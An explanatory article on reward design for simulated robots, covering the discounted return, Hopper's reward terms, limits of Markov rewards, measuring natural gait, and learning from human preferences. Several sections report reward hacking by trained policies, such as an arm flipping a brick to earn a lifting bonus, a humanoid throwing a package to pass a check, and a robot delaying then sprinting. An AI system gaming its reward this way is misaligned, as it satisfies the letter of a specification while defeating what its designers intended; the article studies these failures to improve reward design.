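# Reward specification gaps in simulated robotics: why some objectives resist a formula, and how learning from preferences addresses them

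## What is a reward function in a simulated robot task, and where can it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces the reward. Roboticists use reinforcement learning to teach machines to walk, run, grasp and balance, mostly in computer simulation. Usually a person, or lately a language model, writes the reward function as a short piece of code, and the robot learns whatever gets the most reward under that code. This can go wrong when the code doesn't match what the designer wants. Some goals, such as a natural gait or a clean backflip, are hard to put into code at all.

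### States, actions and returns

A simulated robot task runs in short time steps. At each step, the agent receives the state, a list of numbers describing the robot's situation (joint angles, joint speeds, the height of the body), and returns an action, often a set of motor torques. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. The reward function takes the state and the action and returns a single number.

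Training aims at the long run, not at the next number alone. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, defines the return from step t as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so a policy that gets there sooner scores slightly higher. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Since chance enters into most tasks, the learning algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, written J(π).

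### Why robots learn in simulators

A physics simulator computes how a body moves. MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is among the most widely used. The user describes the robot's parts, joints and motors in a text file. A single function then calculates the forces, including those between the feet and the ground, and advances the simulation by one time step, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*.

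Trial and error takes a lot of practice, and practice on a real robot is slow and expensive. A humanoid learning to climb stairs will damage itself and perhaps injure people nearby. In simulation a fall does no damage, and many copies of the robot can practise at once. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak et al., 2021) runs both the physics and the learning on a single graphics processor, with tens of thousands of copies side by side. Its four-legged Ant learned to run well in 20 seconds and its Humanoid in 4 minutes. OpenAI had earlier needed 30 hours on a cluster with 6,144 processor cores to teach a simulated hand to turn a cube, and Isaac Gym reached similar performance in about an hour on one chip. Its successor, *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025), adds realistic camera images and a wider range of simulated sensors. The robotics company Figure also trained its humanoid's walking controller in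 parallel simulation, generating years of simulated experience in a few hours, according to its *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*.

Simulation also gives the reward function unusually complete data about the robot. At every step, Makoviychuk and colleagues' system provides the position, orientation and velocity of each body part, the angle and speed of each joint, the forces acting at the joints, and the contact forces on each part. A real robot would need a sensor for each of these, and for some of them no convenient sensor exists. Whoever writes a reward for a simulated robot therefore seldom lacks measurements, but may struggle to decide which combination of them to reward.

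### A standard reward, term by term

Hopper is one of the oldest test tasks in the field. It is a flat, one-legged figure made of a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with a motor at each of the three hinges between them, and its job is to hop forward. The version in Gymnasium's *Hopper* documentation (Gymnasium is an open-source library of such tasks) gives the policy 11 numbers as its state and takes three torques, each between −1 and 1, as the action. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds. The reward at each step is

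$$r = 1 + \frac{dx}{dt} - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2)$$

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The hopper receives it as long as its torso stays above 0.7 metres and leans no more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. By default, the episode ends if the torso goes outside those limits. The middle term is forward speed in metres per second. The last term is a penalty on effort, equal to the sum of the squared torques times a small weight.

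If the torso moves forward 1.6 centimetres in one 0.008-second step while the motors apply torques of 0.5, −0.5 and 1, its speed is 0.016 / 0.008 = 2 metres per second, which adds 2 to the reward. The squared torques add up to 1.5, which gives a penalty of 0.0015. With the bonus of 1, the total reward for the step is 2.9985.

The sizes of these terms matter as much as their presence. A hopper that stands still for the full 8 seconds earns a reward of about 1,000, more than a quarter of Gymnasium's reward threshold of 3,800 for the task. Reaching that threshold takes an average speed of roughly 2.8 metres per second without a fall. The effort penalty is at most 0.003 per step, even with all three motors at full power. That equals the reward for 3 millimetres per second of speed, so the penalty does very little to discourage violent motion.

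The discount factor is also part of the specification, although it is not in the reward formula. In MushroomRL's source code, the Hopper environment uses the same weights and a default discount factor of γ = 0.99. At that setting, a reward one second ahead counts for 0.28 of its value, and a reward two seconds ahead for 0.08. In training, each action's value therefore depends mostly on what happens in the next second or so, even if the designer also cares about the other seven seconds of the episode.

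The formula does not measure how the hopping looks. Two policies with the same speed, effort and time upright score the same, even if one bounds along and the other judders on its toe. Hopper is typical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used eight MuJoCo tasks from the same family, whose rewards were all built from distances, positions and velocities, with no operation more complex than squaring.

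Even a formula this short can be programmed incorrectly. Before the current version of the task, Gymnasium's code by default gave the hopper the bonus for staying up even on the step in which it fell. A fall also ends the episode by default, so the error added at most one point per episode.

### The reward specification gap and two other faults

A reward function must be designed so that the policy that maximises it achieves the objective people had in mind (*RoboReward*, 2026). The reward specification gap is the difference between that objective and what the function rewards. The fallen hopper's bonus is a gap caused by a mistake. Omitting a term for tidy hopping leaves another gap, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a benchmark score.

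A robot can also behave badly under a perfectly good reward, so it helps to know where else to look. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, write the designer's problem in a form that keeps the parts separate:

$$R^\star \in \arg\max_R \; S(L(E, R), I)$$

The goal is to choose a reward R so that, when the learning algorithm L trains a policy in the environment E, the resulting behaviour gets the best score S for matching the instruction I. A disappointing result may come from R, L or E.

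If L is at fault, the policy has failed to maximise its reward, and another policy with a higher return would have done what the designer wanted. Reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), and the remedy is more training or a better algorithm. But better training, if anything, makes a specification gap worse. It can also expose a gap that weak training had hidden. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task from the same family as Hopper, one well-optimised policy learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator.

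If E is at fault, the policy behaves well in simulation and badly on the real robot. Figure's engineers acknowledge that a simulated robot is at best an approximation, and that training in simulation guarantees success only on simulated robots. Their remedy, which doesn't change the reward, is to vary the physical properties of the simulated robots so that the policy has to cope with a range of bodies that hopefully includes the real one.

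In practice, people confuse faults in the reward formula with faults in training. Figure describes a policy that lacks heel-strikes and arm-swing as having converged to a "sub-optimal" strategy, which sounds like a failure of learning. But the company's solution was to add a term that rewards resemblance to recorded human walking. If that change fixed the gait, the fault was in the formula. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term, the "behavioral gap", for the average discrepancy between what a trained policy does and what the user wanted. That is a sensible measure, but it includes the effects of poor training as well as those of a poor formula, whereas the reward specification gap concerns only the formula.

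### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a gap in the reward specification, scoring highly on the given reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and stuffs things into the wrong cabinets.

Skalse and colleagues define a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. In symbols, with J as the expected return, there are two policies π and π′ with J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

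The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would score them 1 and 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms that scores better on it is worse for the owner, so it is safe in the formal sense. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, so a specification gap can exist without hacking.

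Such safe cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the comparison covers every policy, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. When two rewards weight these visits differently, there is nearly always a change in behaviour that raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

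Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this condition too strict to be useful, since hardly any practical reward meets it. They note that designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the true objective there. In road traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and they define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This seems to describe robot rewards better. Forward speed is a fair sign of good hopping among the gaits a person would think of, and the trouble comes from gaits nobody thought of. The theorem is still useful as a warning that optimising a plausible formula may not produce the intended behaviour.

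### Tasks a program can check and tasks people judge by looking

The likely size of the gap depends a good deal on the task. If a robot arm must bring its hand to a target, a program can give a reward of 1 when the hand is within two centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise. This reward may be slow to learn from, because early attempts all score 0, but it leaves little doubt about what counts as success. Sadikoglu and colleagues put holding a set speed in the same class. They consider posture, limb coordination and style of movement harder, because people can recognise these on sight more easily than they can specify them.

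Lee and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package, standing behind it and pushing it gently to a target. The success check tests only whether the package has arrived. When Eureka, an earlier system that uses a language model, wrote the reward code, the humanoid threw the package and still passed the check. Lee and colleagues therefore report a separate rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the filmed behaviour fits the instruction.

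Some tasks that seem a matter of style can still be scored by a formula. In a trot, for example, diagonally opposite legs swing together, so a program can detect it from foot contacts. Sadikoglu and colleagues scored a four-legged robot's trot by multiplying measures of survival, speed, contact timing and smoothness. Even with this score, they had people watch pairs of robot behaviours and choose the better one. For a graceful walk, there is no agreed list of what to measure.

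## Why is natural-looking motion so hard to write as a formula?

Writing a reward for graceful or natural movement involves several difficulties. Some rule out certain kinds of formula, while others only make a formula slow and laborious to write. Most of them appear in one short reward that OpenAI's researchers wrote for a backflip.

### A hand-written backflip reward

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the code of a reward that makes Hopper, the one-legged figure, flip backwards. At each time step the reward is

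$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

where ω is the torso's backward spin speed, h is its height, p is the joint effort (each motor's torque times the speed of its joint, added up over the three joints) and b is the speed of backward drift. Each part makes sense. Spin multiplies everything else, so a hopper that doesn't rotate earns nothing. Height gives it time to get all the way round. The standard Hopper reward penalises effort, but a flip needs a hard push, so here effort adds to the reward.

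The numbers in this table are invented, purely to illustrate how the formula ranks two moments of motion:

| Illustrative case | Spin | Height | Effort | Drift | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean flip | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.025) = 7.9 |
| Low tumble | 8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 8 × (1 + 0.18 + 0.1 + 0) = 10.2 |

The tumble scores higher because extra spin raises the whole reward in proportion, while extra height raises it only a little. With its other values unchanged, the clean flip would need a height of about 2.7 to match the tumble's reward.

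The formula also has no term for landing upright. The standard task limits how far the hopper can lean, but that limit has to be switched off for any flip. A bad landing still reduces later reward, which training takes into account, because a hopper lying on the ground can't easily spin again. Perhaps for this reason, the hopper did learn to flip with the formula, though OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip learned from about 900 human comparisons.

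The researchers had spent two hours on the formula. With a little longer, they could have added a term for landing upright, because the state includes the torso's angle, but it is much less clear what term they could have added to reward elegance.

### Many motions achieve the same task

A reward for completing a task usually doesn't specify how to do it, partly because robots have more joints than the task requires. Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, simulated a robot dog about the size of a toy poodle, with three joints in each leg and four in the spine. Fixing the positions of the four feet takes 12 coordinates, but the robot has 16 joints, so infinitely many poses of the back may fit the same footprints. A reward for speed distinguishes between these poses only when one is faster than another.

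How a robot moves often doesn't matter. When a robot arm reaches for a target in an empty workspace, any path will do. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that this changes once people are nearby. When a robot hands someone an object, for example, the person needs to anticipate from the movement what the robot is aiming for and when it will get there, so a robot that completes the task may still be hard to work with.

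A task reward is incomplete because many different motions can solve the same task. A designer can complete it by adding a term that favours some motions over others, as long as they know what to favour and the reward function has the information to detect it.

### Quality lies in the timing of a whole movement

A limp shows only over successive steps, so a still picture of a limping person can look healthy. Standard reward functions are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. The state includes speeds, so such a reward can penalise a joint that moves too fast. But it can't depend on whether this stride took as long as the last one unless the state records the last stride's duration.

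Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this restriction makes some tasks impossible to express. They describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, and a Markov reward expresses it if all of these policies have the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one. For example, no Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the agent's state consists only of its position.

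A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot walks past two posts. It may pass them on the left or on the right, as long as it picks the same side both times. Between the posts it returns to the middle, so its state at the second post doesn't show which side it took at the first. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left or right at the first post, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second, with any discount already included. Then

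$$(L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2) = (L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2)$$

The left side is the sum of the returns of the two consistent routes, and the right side is the sum for the two mixed routes. Because the sums are equal, the mixed routes can't both score below the consistent ones. If both consistent routes are optimal, both mixed routes are too. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure and the opposite rule, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

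They also show that for some tasks no choice of discount factor helps. To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies poorly represent what a roboticist would ask for, so the experiment doesn't show how often real aims have no suitable reward.

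If the designer had one exact policy in mind, a Markov reward would be easy to write. It would give 1 for the action that policy would take in the current state and 0 for any other. The difficulty arises when several behaviours are acceptable but a mixture of them isn't. The theorem isn't about gaits, but natural movement is probably like this. A person can walk with long, slow steps or short, quick ones, but switching between them at random looks strange.

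### What memory adds

The problem with the posts disappears if the robot's state includes one more number, recording which side of the first post the robot passed. The reward can then be 1 if the robot passes the second post on the same side and 0 otherwise.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, made this point general. Abel and Dabney are among the paper's authors, so it partly answers their own earlier result. It starts from a designer's preferences between whole histories, a history being everything that happened up to some moment, and it allows for histories that occur only with some probability. The preferences must meet four conditions from the decision theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

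- The designer can compare any two options, if only to call them equal.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- If one option is best and another worst, some gamble between them is exactly as good as an option in the middle.

Some score u for histories then fits the preferences, and the reward for a step t after a history h is the amount by which the step raises the score:

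$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h)$$

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition. Putting the same first step before two possible continuations may shrink the preference between them by a fixed factor, but it must not reverse that preference. The two-post example breaks this rule because the better side on which to pass the second post is whichever side was chosen at the first.

So with enough memory, a reward exists for any preferences that are consistent in this sense. But the proof doesn't specify u, and Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward may require complete memory of the past, which no limited machine has. Abel and colleagues likewise doubt that it is reasonable in general to learn rewards on whole histories, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. In practice, designers therefore look for a short summary of the past that contains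 what matters.

For a double backflip, the summary is a single count. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, wanted Hopper to turn over twice in each jump. A hopper coming down after one turn can have the same height, pose and speeds as a hopper coming down after two. A designer could add a counter c to the state, set it to 0 at take-off and raise it by 1 with every full backward turn. The reward is then simple:

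$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the hopper lands upright with } c = 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the counter in the state, the reward is Markov again. Like other all-or-nothing rewards, it might be slow to learn from, but it specifies the number of turns.

Kim and colleagues instead trained a reward model, a neural network that replaces the reward formula, and gave it the recent history of states and actions as input. After 300 human comparisons, the hopper could do a double backflip. It failed to learn one when the reward model used only the current state and action.

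That result fits the theory but doesn't prove that the task needs memory. In maze tasks from the same paper, a program labeled the comparisons using a Markov reward, so memory was unnecessary. The model with memory still led to an average score of 50, against 26 for the model without it, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Memory can evidently make a reward easier to learn, as well as make new rewards possible.

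Style is hard to write as a formula because it is unclear what information about the earlier motion a reward function should track. For a double flip, it clearly needs a count of turns, but no one has a comparable summary for grace.

### The terms have no common unit

Even after a designer has chosen what to measure in a walk, such as speed, energy, uprightness and smoothness, the formula still has to combine the measurements, and there is no natural way to convert metres per second into degrees of lean. Kim and colleagues name this as one of the main burdens of writing rewards for locomotion. OpenAI's backflip code weights height at 0.3 and effort at 0.1 without explanation.

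Hafner and colleagues tuned most of their robot dog's gaits by searching for settings that minimised a cost. The cost formula has 11 weights, ranging from 50 for errors in position down to 1/800 for the peak force on a foot. The researchers chose the weights to bring the terms to similar orders of magnitude. This keeps one term from dominating the others, but it doesn't reflect how much each term matters to someone watching. The researchers then looked at the gaits produced by the settings with good scores and picked the ones that looked natural to them.

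Weights like these are arbitrary in practice. In principle, a designer who can name a break-even point for every trade-off, such as how much speed to give up for one degree less of lean, could work out the weights by answering enough questions. Answering them would be tedious, and the answers might change from one speed to the next.

A designer may want the robot to walk as fast as possible without ever limping, even if limping would make it faster. Bowling and colleagues show that goals like this, which maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another, can violate the conditions that a single-number reward requires.

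Using several rewards at once avoids some of these problems. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward made of several numbers can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the example of the two posts, one total could go up by 1 for passing the first post on the left and down by 1 for passing the second on the left, while a second total does the reverse. Without discounting, both totals end at 0 on a consistent route, and one of them ends below 0 on a mixed route. Requiring both totals to end at 0 or above therefore selects exactly the consistent routes, without any memory. However, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one number, so a designer who uses several needs an algorithm that can handle them.

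### People recognise good motion without being able to define it

Someone has to supply the list of measurements, and people seem better at judging motion than at explaining their judgments. The best evidence comes from animation. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) asked people which of four computer-generated human movements looked best, with "all good" and "all bad" as further options. Ten people independently answered the same 312 questions, and all ten gave the same answer on 82% of them.

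The researchers then checked how often existing measures of motion quality agreed with the human choice between two movements. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Hand-made rules about jerkiness, acceleration, contact with the ground and feet sinking into the floor scored between 54% and 72%. Measures of distance from a recorded human movement did no better, at 52% to 64%, partly because a recording is only one of many reasonable ways to perform an action. A neural network trained on about 47,000 human comparisons reached 85%, and 81% on movements from a different generator.

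The paper illustrates the weakness of the rules with an arm that twists in a way no human arm can, which a rule about foot contact doesn't cover. Someone could write a rule for twisted arms, and then another for the next fault, but the researchers consider it infeasible to write all the rules of human motion by hand.

Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. The ten people had been trained, had passed a test and worked from a list of faults to reject, including jitter and sliding feet. Some of their agreement therefore came from applying the list, which suggests that part of what makes motion look natural can be put into words. The study also tested each hand-made rule alone, and a well-weighted combination might have come closer to the human choices.

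Asking viewers for their criteria helps only a little. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how human-like a robot's motion was in a test on handwritten letters, then rated from 1 to 5 how much various factors had influenced them. Position averaged 3.71, the sequence of the movement 3.57, force 3.52 and speed 2.81. The questionnaire supplied the factors, and people may be wrong about what influenced their judgments. Even if the ratings are accurate, a designer who learns that position matters still doesn't know which positions look human.

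One of Hafner and colleagues' viewers liked a gait because it "didn't have too much or too little wiggle". Any listener would understand this, but to use this criterion in a reward, a designer would have to define wiggle, measure it and find the right amount.

A suitable function may exist even if people can't write it down. The trained network in the animation study is itself a function from a movement to a number, with far more parameters than anyone would set by hand.

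### The right amount depends on the body, the speed and the viewer

Hafner and colleagues ran the most direct test of what looks natural on a four-legged robot. They used a conventional controller, with no learned policy, and gave their simulated dog five ways of using its spine:

- The fixed version kept the spine rigid.
- The stiffness version let it flex like a spring whose stiffness varied over each stride.
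- The foot-tracking version bent it to follow the feet.
- The real-dog version swung it in a rhythm based on measurements of beagles.
- The optimised version swung it in a similar rhythm, with settings from the cost-minimising search.

The researchers filmed each version walking, trotting and turning, and recruited 50 people online to watch 18 videos. Each video showed the fixed spine beside two of the other versions, and the viewer chose the most natural and the least natural of the three. The results exclude one person who regularly chose the same gait as both most and least natural.

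The optimised version ranked first overall, followed by foot-tracking and then the fixed spine, and the real-dog version came last. The researchers had expected the real-dog version to come first and the fixed spine last. The rankings also varied with speed and gait. Among the four moving spines, the stiffness version ranked fourth in walking and first in trotting.

Hafner and colleagues suspect that the real-dog version failed because of body size. Small and large dogs move differently, and viewers couldn't tell the robot's size from the videos, so they may have compared it with a larger dog. Another possible explanation is that the real-dog version was a simple wave with hand-chosen settings, whereas the researchers had picked the other moving spines partly because they looked natural. The study therefore doesn't show that real dogs' movement looks unnatural on a robot, but it does suggest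 that a reward for one fixed spine pattern would be wrong at some speeds.

Viewers also disagreed with one another about large spine movements. Many wrote that these looked robotic, but some found that they made the robot look less robotic and more "lively". Viewers may also have chosen the robot they liked instead of judging naturalness. When asked which robot they would most like to interact with, they gave the same answer as for "most natural" 862 times out of 882.

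In *Reality Check* (2026), people rated how human-like gestures looked when different avatars performed them. The effect of the motion on ratings varied with the avatar, and this interaction was statistically significant, but the motion itself mattered much more. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.56 for the motion and 0.14 for the interaction. A formula tuned on one body may therefore remain largely useful on another, at least for gestures.

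A single reward may not work for many different robots. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them, even when the states and actions are the same. A reward that also takes the robot's size and build as inputs can avoid this, but it gives the designer more to tune.

### The case that naturalness can be measured

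Some researchers argue that natural motion can be measured. *Humanoid Factors* points to robust regularities in how people adjust their speed and timing to a task, many of which researchers already model mathematically. If human movement follows laws, a program can check whether a robot's movement follows them too.

In *PP-Motion*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured the physical plausibility of animated movements by calculating how much each would have to change before a simulated body could perform it. This gives a graded score without human judges. When they trained a network on these scores together with human choices, it predicted the human choices better than an earlier network trained on the choices alone. Physical plausibility is therefore related to natural appearance, but a movement can have one without the other. The paper shows a natural-looking movement that ends in a fall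 in the simulator, and an odd-looking one that the simulator runs without trouble. The score would be of little help in judging how natural a simulated robot looks, because everything the robot does already obeys the simulator's physics.

The most detailed attempt for walking robots is the Gait Divergence Analysis Framework. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the framework and uses it to compare existing recordings of 22 young adults on a treadmill with a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, walking on level ground under its manufacturer's controller. The comparison covers 28 speeds, from 0.5 to 1.85 metres per second.

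For each joint, the framework measures how closely the robot's curve over one stride correlates with the human curve. It does this for the joint's angle, its torque and its power, and combines the averages over all joints with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

$$R = 0.5\,\bar r_{\text{angle}} + 0.3\,\bar r_{\text{torque}} + 0.2\,\bar r_{\text{power}}$$

The overall index also includes the robot's left-right asymmetry in joint angles (A_angle), its left-right asymmetry in mechanical work (A_work), and the difference in work between robot and human (D). Written as one formula, with lower values being better, it is

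$$C = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(A_{\text{angle}} + \tfrac{1}{10}A_{\text{work}} + (1 - R) + \tfrac{1}{10}D\right)$$

The index fell from 0.51 at 0.5 metres per second to 0.29 at 1.5, so the robot's gait came closer to the standard as it sped up. Its hip and knee angles usually correlated with the human ones at above 0.8, while its ankle angles matched less well. The robot drove itself forward with its knees and pushed off too weakly at the ankles. Its left and right sides also differed more than a person's. Feng and colleagues suggest that training can settle on any stable gait that satisfies the reward, so it doesn't guarantee symmetry unless symmetry is explicitly required.

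This shows that many aspects of a gait are measurable, but combining them raises the problem of units again. Feng and colleagues gave angles the largest weight because angles are the most repeatable measurement, whereas torque is noisier and power more sensitive to errors. Those are reasons about data quality, with no bearing on what a viewer notices. They divided the two work terms by 10 because the units differ so much. That choice affects the findings, as a recalculation from their published values shows:

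| Speed (m/s) | Robot, published index | Robot, without the two work terms | Recorded people, on the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The robot does best at the highest speed either way. Feng and colleagues also single out slow walking as a particular weakness, but without the work terms the three lowest speeds score almost the same. In the last column, people don't score 0 on the index even when compared with themselves, because they too are somewhat asymmetric. A perfectly symmetric robot could therefore gain points for being more regular than a human.

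Feng and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether the robot looked natural. They describe the motion of modern humanoids as visually human-like, yet report large differences from human motion. Torque, power and work are invisible on video, so the index can give a low score to a walk that viewers would accept. It can also miss differences that viewers would see, because a correlation compares the shapes of two curves but not their sizes. A joint that swings half as far as a human's, with the same timing, gets a perfect score on that term. The framework's measure of biomechanical similarity to people is useful, but how well it predicts what people call natural is an open question.

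### Which difficulties are fundamental

Two of the difficulties are limits in principle on what particular kinds of formula can express. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express some requirements for consistency over time, unless it is given suitable memory. A single-number reward can't represent some goals that include a strict limit, though using several numbers allows more goals to be represented.

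Viewers disagree about which motion looks natural, and this is a deeper obstacle because it concerns the objective itself. If one person finds a large movement lively and another finds it robotic, no reward can satisfy both. A designer has to either choose whose judgment counts or average many people's judgments and accept that some will dislike the result.

The remaining difficulties can be overcome with enough work. An extra term can choose among many successful motions, patient questioning can set most weights, and separate tuning can deal with each body and speed. Unstated criteria probably take the most work, since someone has to watch the robot, notice a fault, work out how to measure it and train again. None of these studies had people keep refining a written formula until its scores matched viewers' judgments, so nobody knows how long that would take for a natural walk.

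## What do simulated robots do when the written reward leaves something out?

Designers often find out what a reward lacks by watching the robot they trained with it. The robot may do the task in an odd way, or collect the reward without doing the task. The designer then adds a term and trains again. After enough rounds, a reward for plain walking can have fifteen terms. Language models can now write and revise these terms, which saves a lot of labour, but someone still has to supply a way to tell good behaviour from bad.

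### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards, which are given for progress towards a goal. At each time step, the arm received 0.125 when its fingers were around the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the stack was finished.

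The researchers reasoned that the brick could be high enough to count as lifted only if the arm was holding it. But at one stage the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. When the brick lay upside down on the table, its underside was high enough to count as lifted. The reward didn't check whether the brick was the right way up or whether the fingers were holding it.

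A blog post by DeepMind (2020) made the case famous, but described the arm as being rewarded for the height of the brick's underside. Krakovna corrected this in a reply to a reader below a copy of the post, *Specification gaming*. The arm actually received a fixed bonus once the underside passed 3 centimetres. This explains why it didn't go on to place the upturned brick on top of the other one, which would have been harder and earned the same bonus.

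Under the published values, stacking the brick could earn more than flipping it. Over a 150-step episode without discounting, an arm that kept the brick upturned throughout would earn at most 37.5 from the lifting bonus, while an arm that completed the stack halfway through would earn about 75 from the stack alone. But the flip was much easier to discover. Popov and colleagues met a similar problem when the arm lifted the brick but didn't stack it, because the lifting reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A shaping reward can therefore make a poor strategy easy to learn, even if the intended behaviour still has the highest return.

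### Rocking and sliding

In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a small robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. Its four side-by-side legs can lengthen and shorten, and it can walk or arrange them like the spokes of a wheel and roll. In simulation, a reward for forward progress, staying upright and saving energy produced walking. To make the robot roll, the researchers added a reward for spin.

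Sripada and Warrier tried to make a simulated legged robot roll towards a target by rewarding it for spinning and for moving towards the target. The robot rocked in place when the spin reward dominated, and hopped like a frog, twisting as it went, when the progress reward did. The formula didn't link the two terms, so the robot could earn the spin reward without travelling and the progress reward without rolling. Adjusting the reward alone never produced proper rolling. Sripada and Warrier succeeded after they locked the outer hip joints at 90 degrees, which forced the legs into the shape of a wheel.

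A rule outside the reward formula can also be part of the specification. In the standard humanoid walking task, the episode ends if the torso drops too low, much as in Hopper. Dharna and colleagues recount that Batra and colleagues removed this limit in 2024 while searching for as many different gaits as possible. Their program classified gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and they assumed that a value of 0 for both feet was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor.

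Dharna and colleagues class this as a weakness in the environment, because the robot did move forward as asked. The height limit existed mainly to save computing time and make learning easier, but it was also the only thing requiring the humanoid to stay on its feet. The case is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would find such a gait, because the search deliberately rewarded unusual behaviour.

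### Why rewarding a steady speed produces a trot

Some gaps affect only the style of movement. Many four-legged robots learn to walk from a reward for matching a commanded speed. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, argue that this favours trotting, because a trot keeps the body moving at a nearly constant speed. It also favours many small steps, which rock the body less. Designers usually counteract this by adding a reward for keeping the feet in the air longer. Holding body speed constant takes extra effort, and animals don't commonly do it.

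Rudin and colleagues replaced the speed command with a target position and a deadline. The task reward at each moment was

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T_r}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1 + d^2} & \text{if } t > T - T_r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where d is the distance to the target, t is the time so far, T is the length of the episode (6 seconds) and T_r is the length of the final period in which the reward is available (1 second). Until then, the robot could choose its own route, speed and gait, subject to small penalties for such things as high torques and collisions.

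The robot stopped trotting and adopted an uneven gait with larger, smoother steps, although it received no reward for time in the air. The researchers thought this gait looked more natural. The robot was also more agile than one trained to match a speed. At a 95% success rate, it could cross gaps of 1.2 metres and climb out of pits 0.95 metres deep, compared with 0.15 metres and 0.1 metres for the other robot.

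But the new reward had gaps too, and the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. It did so because of discounting. The task reward arrives at the same time no matter when the robot sets off, but the penalties for effort count for less the later they come. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, a penalty postponed by four seconds counts for only 0.13 of its original value. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

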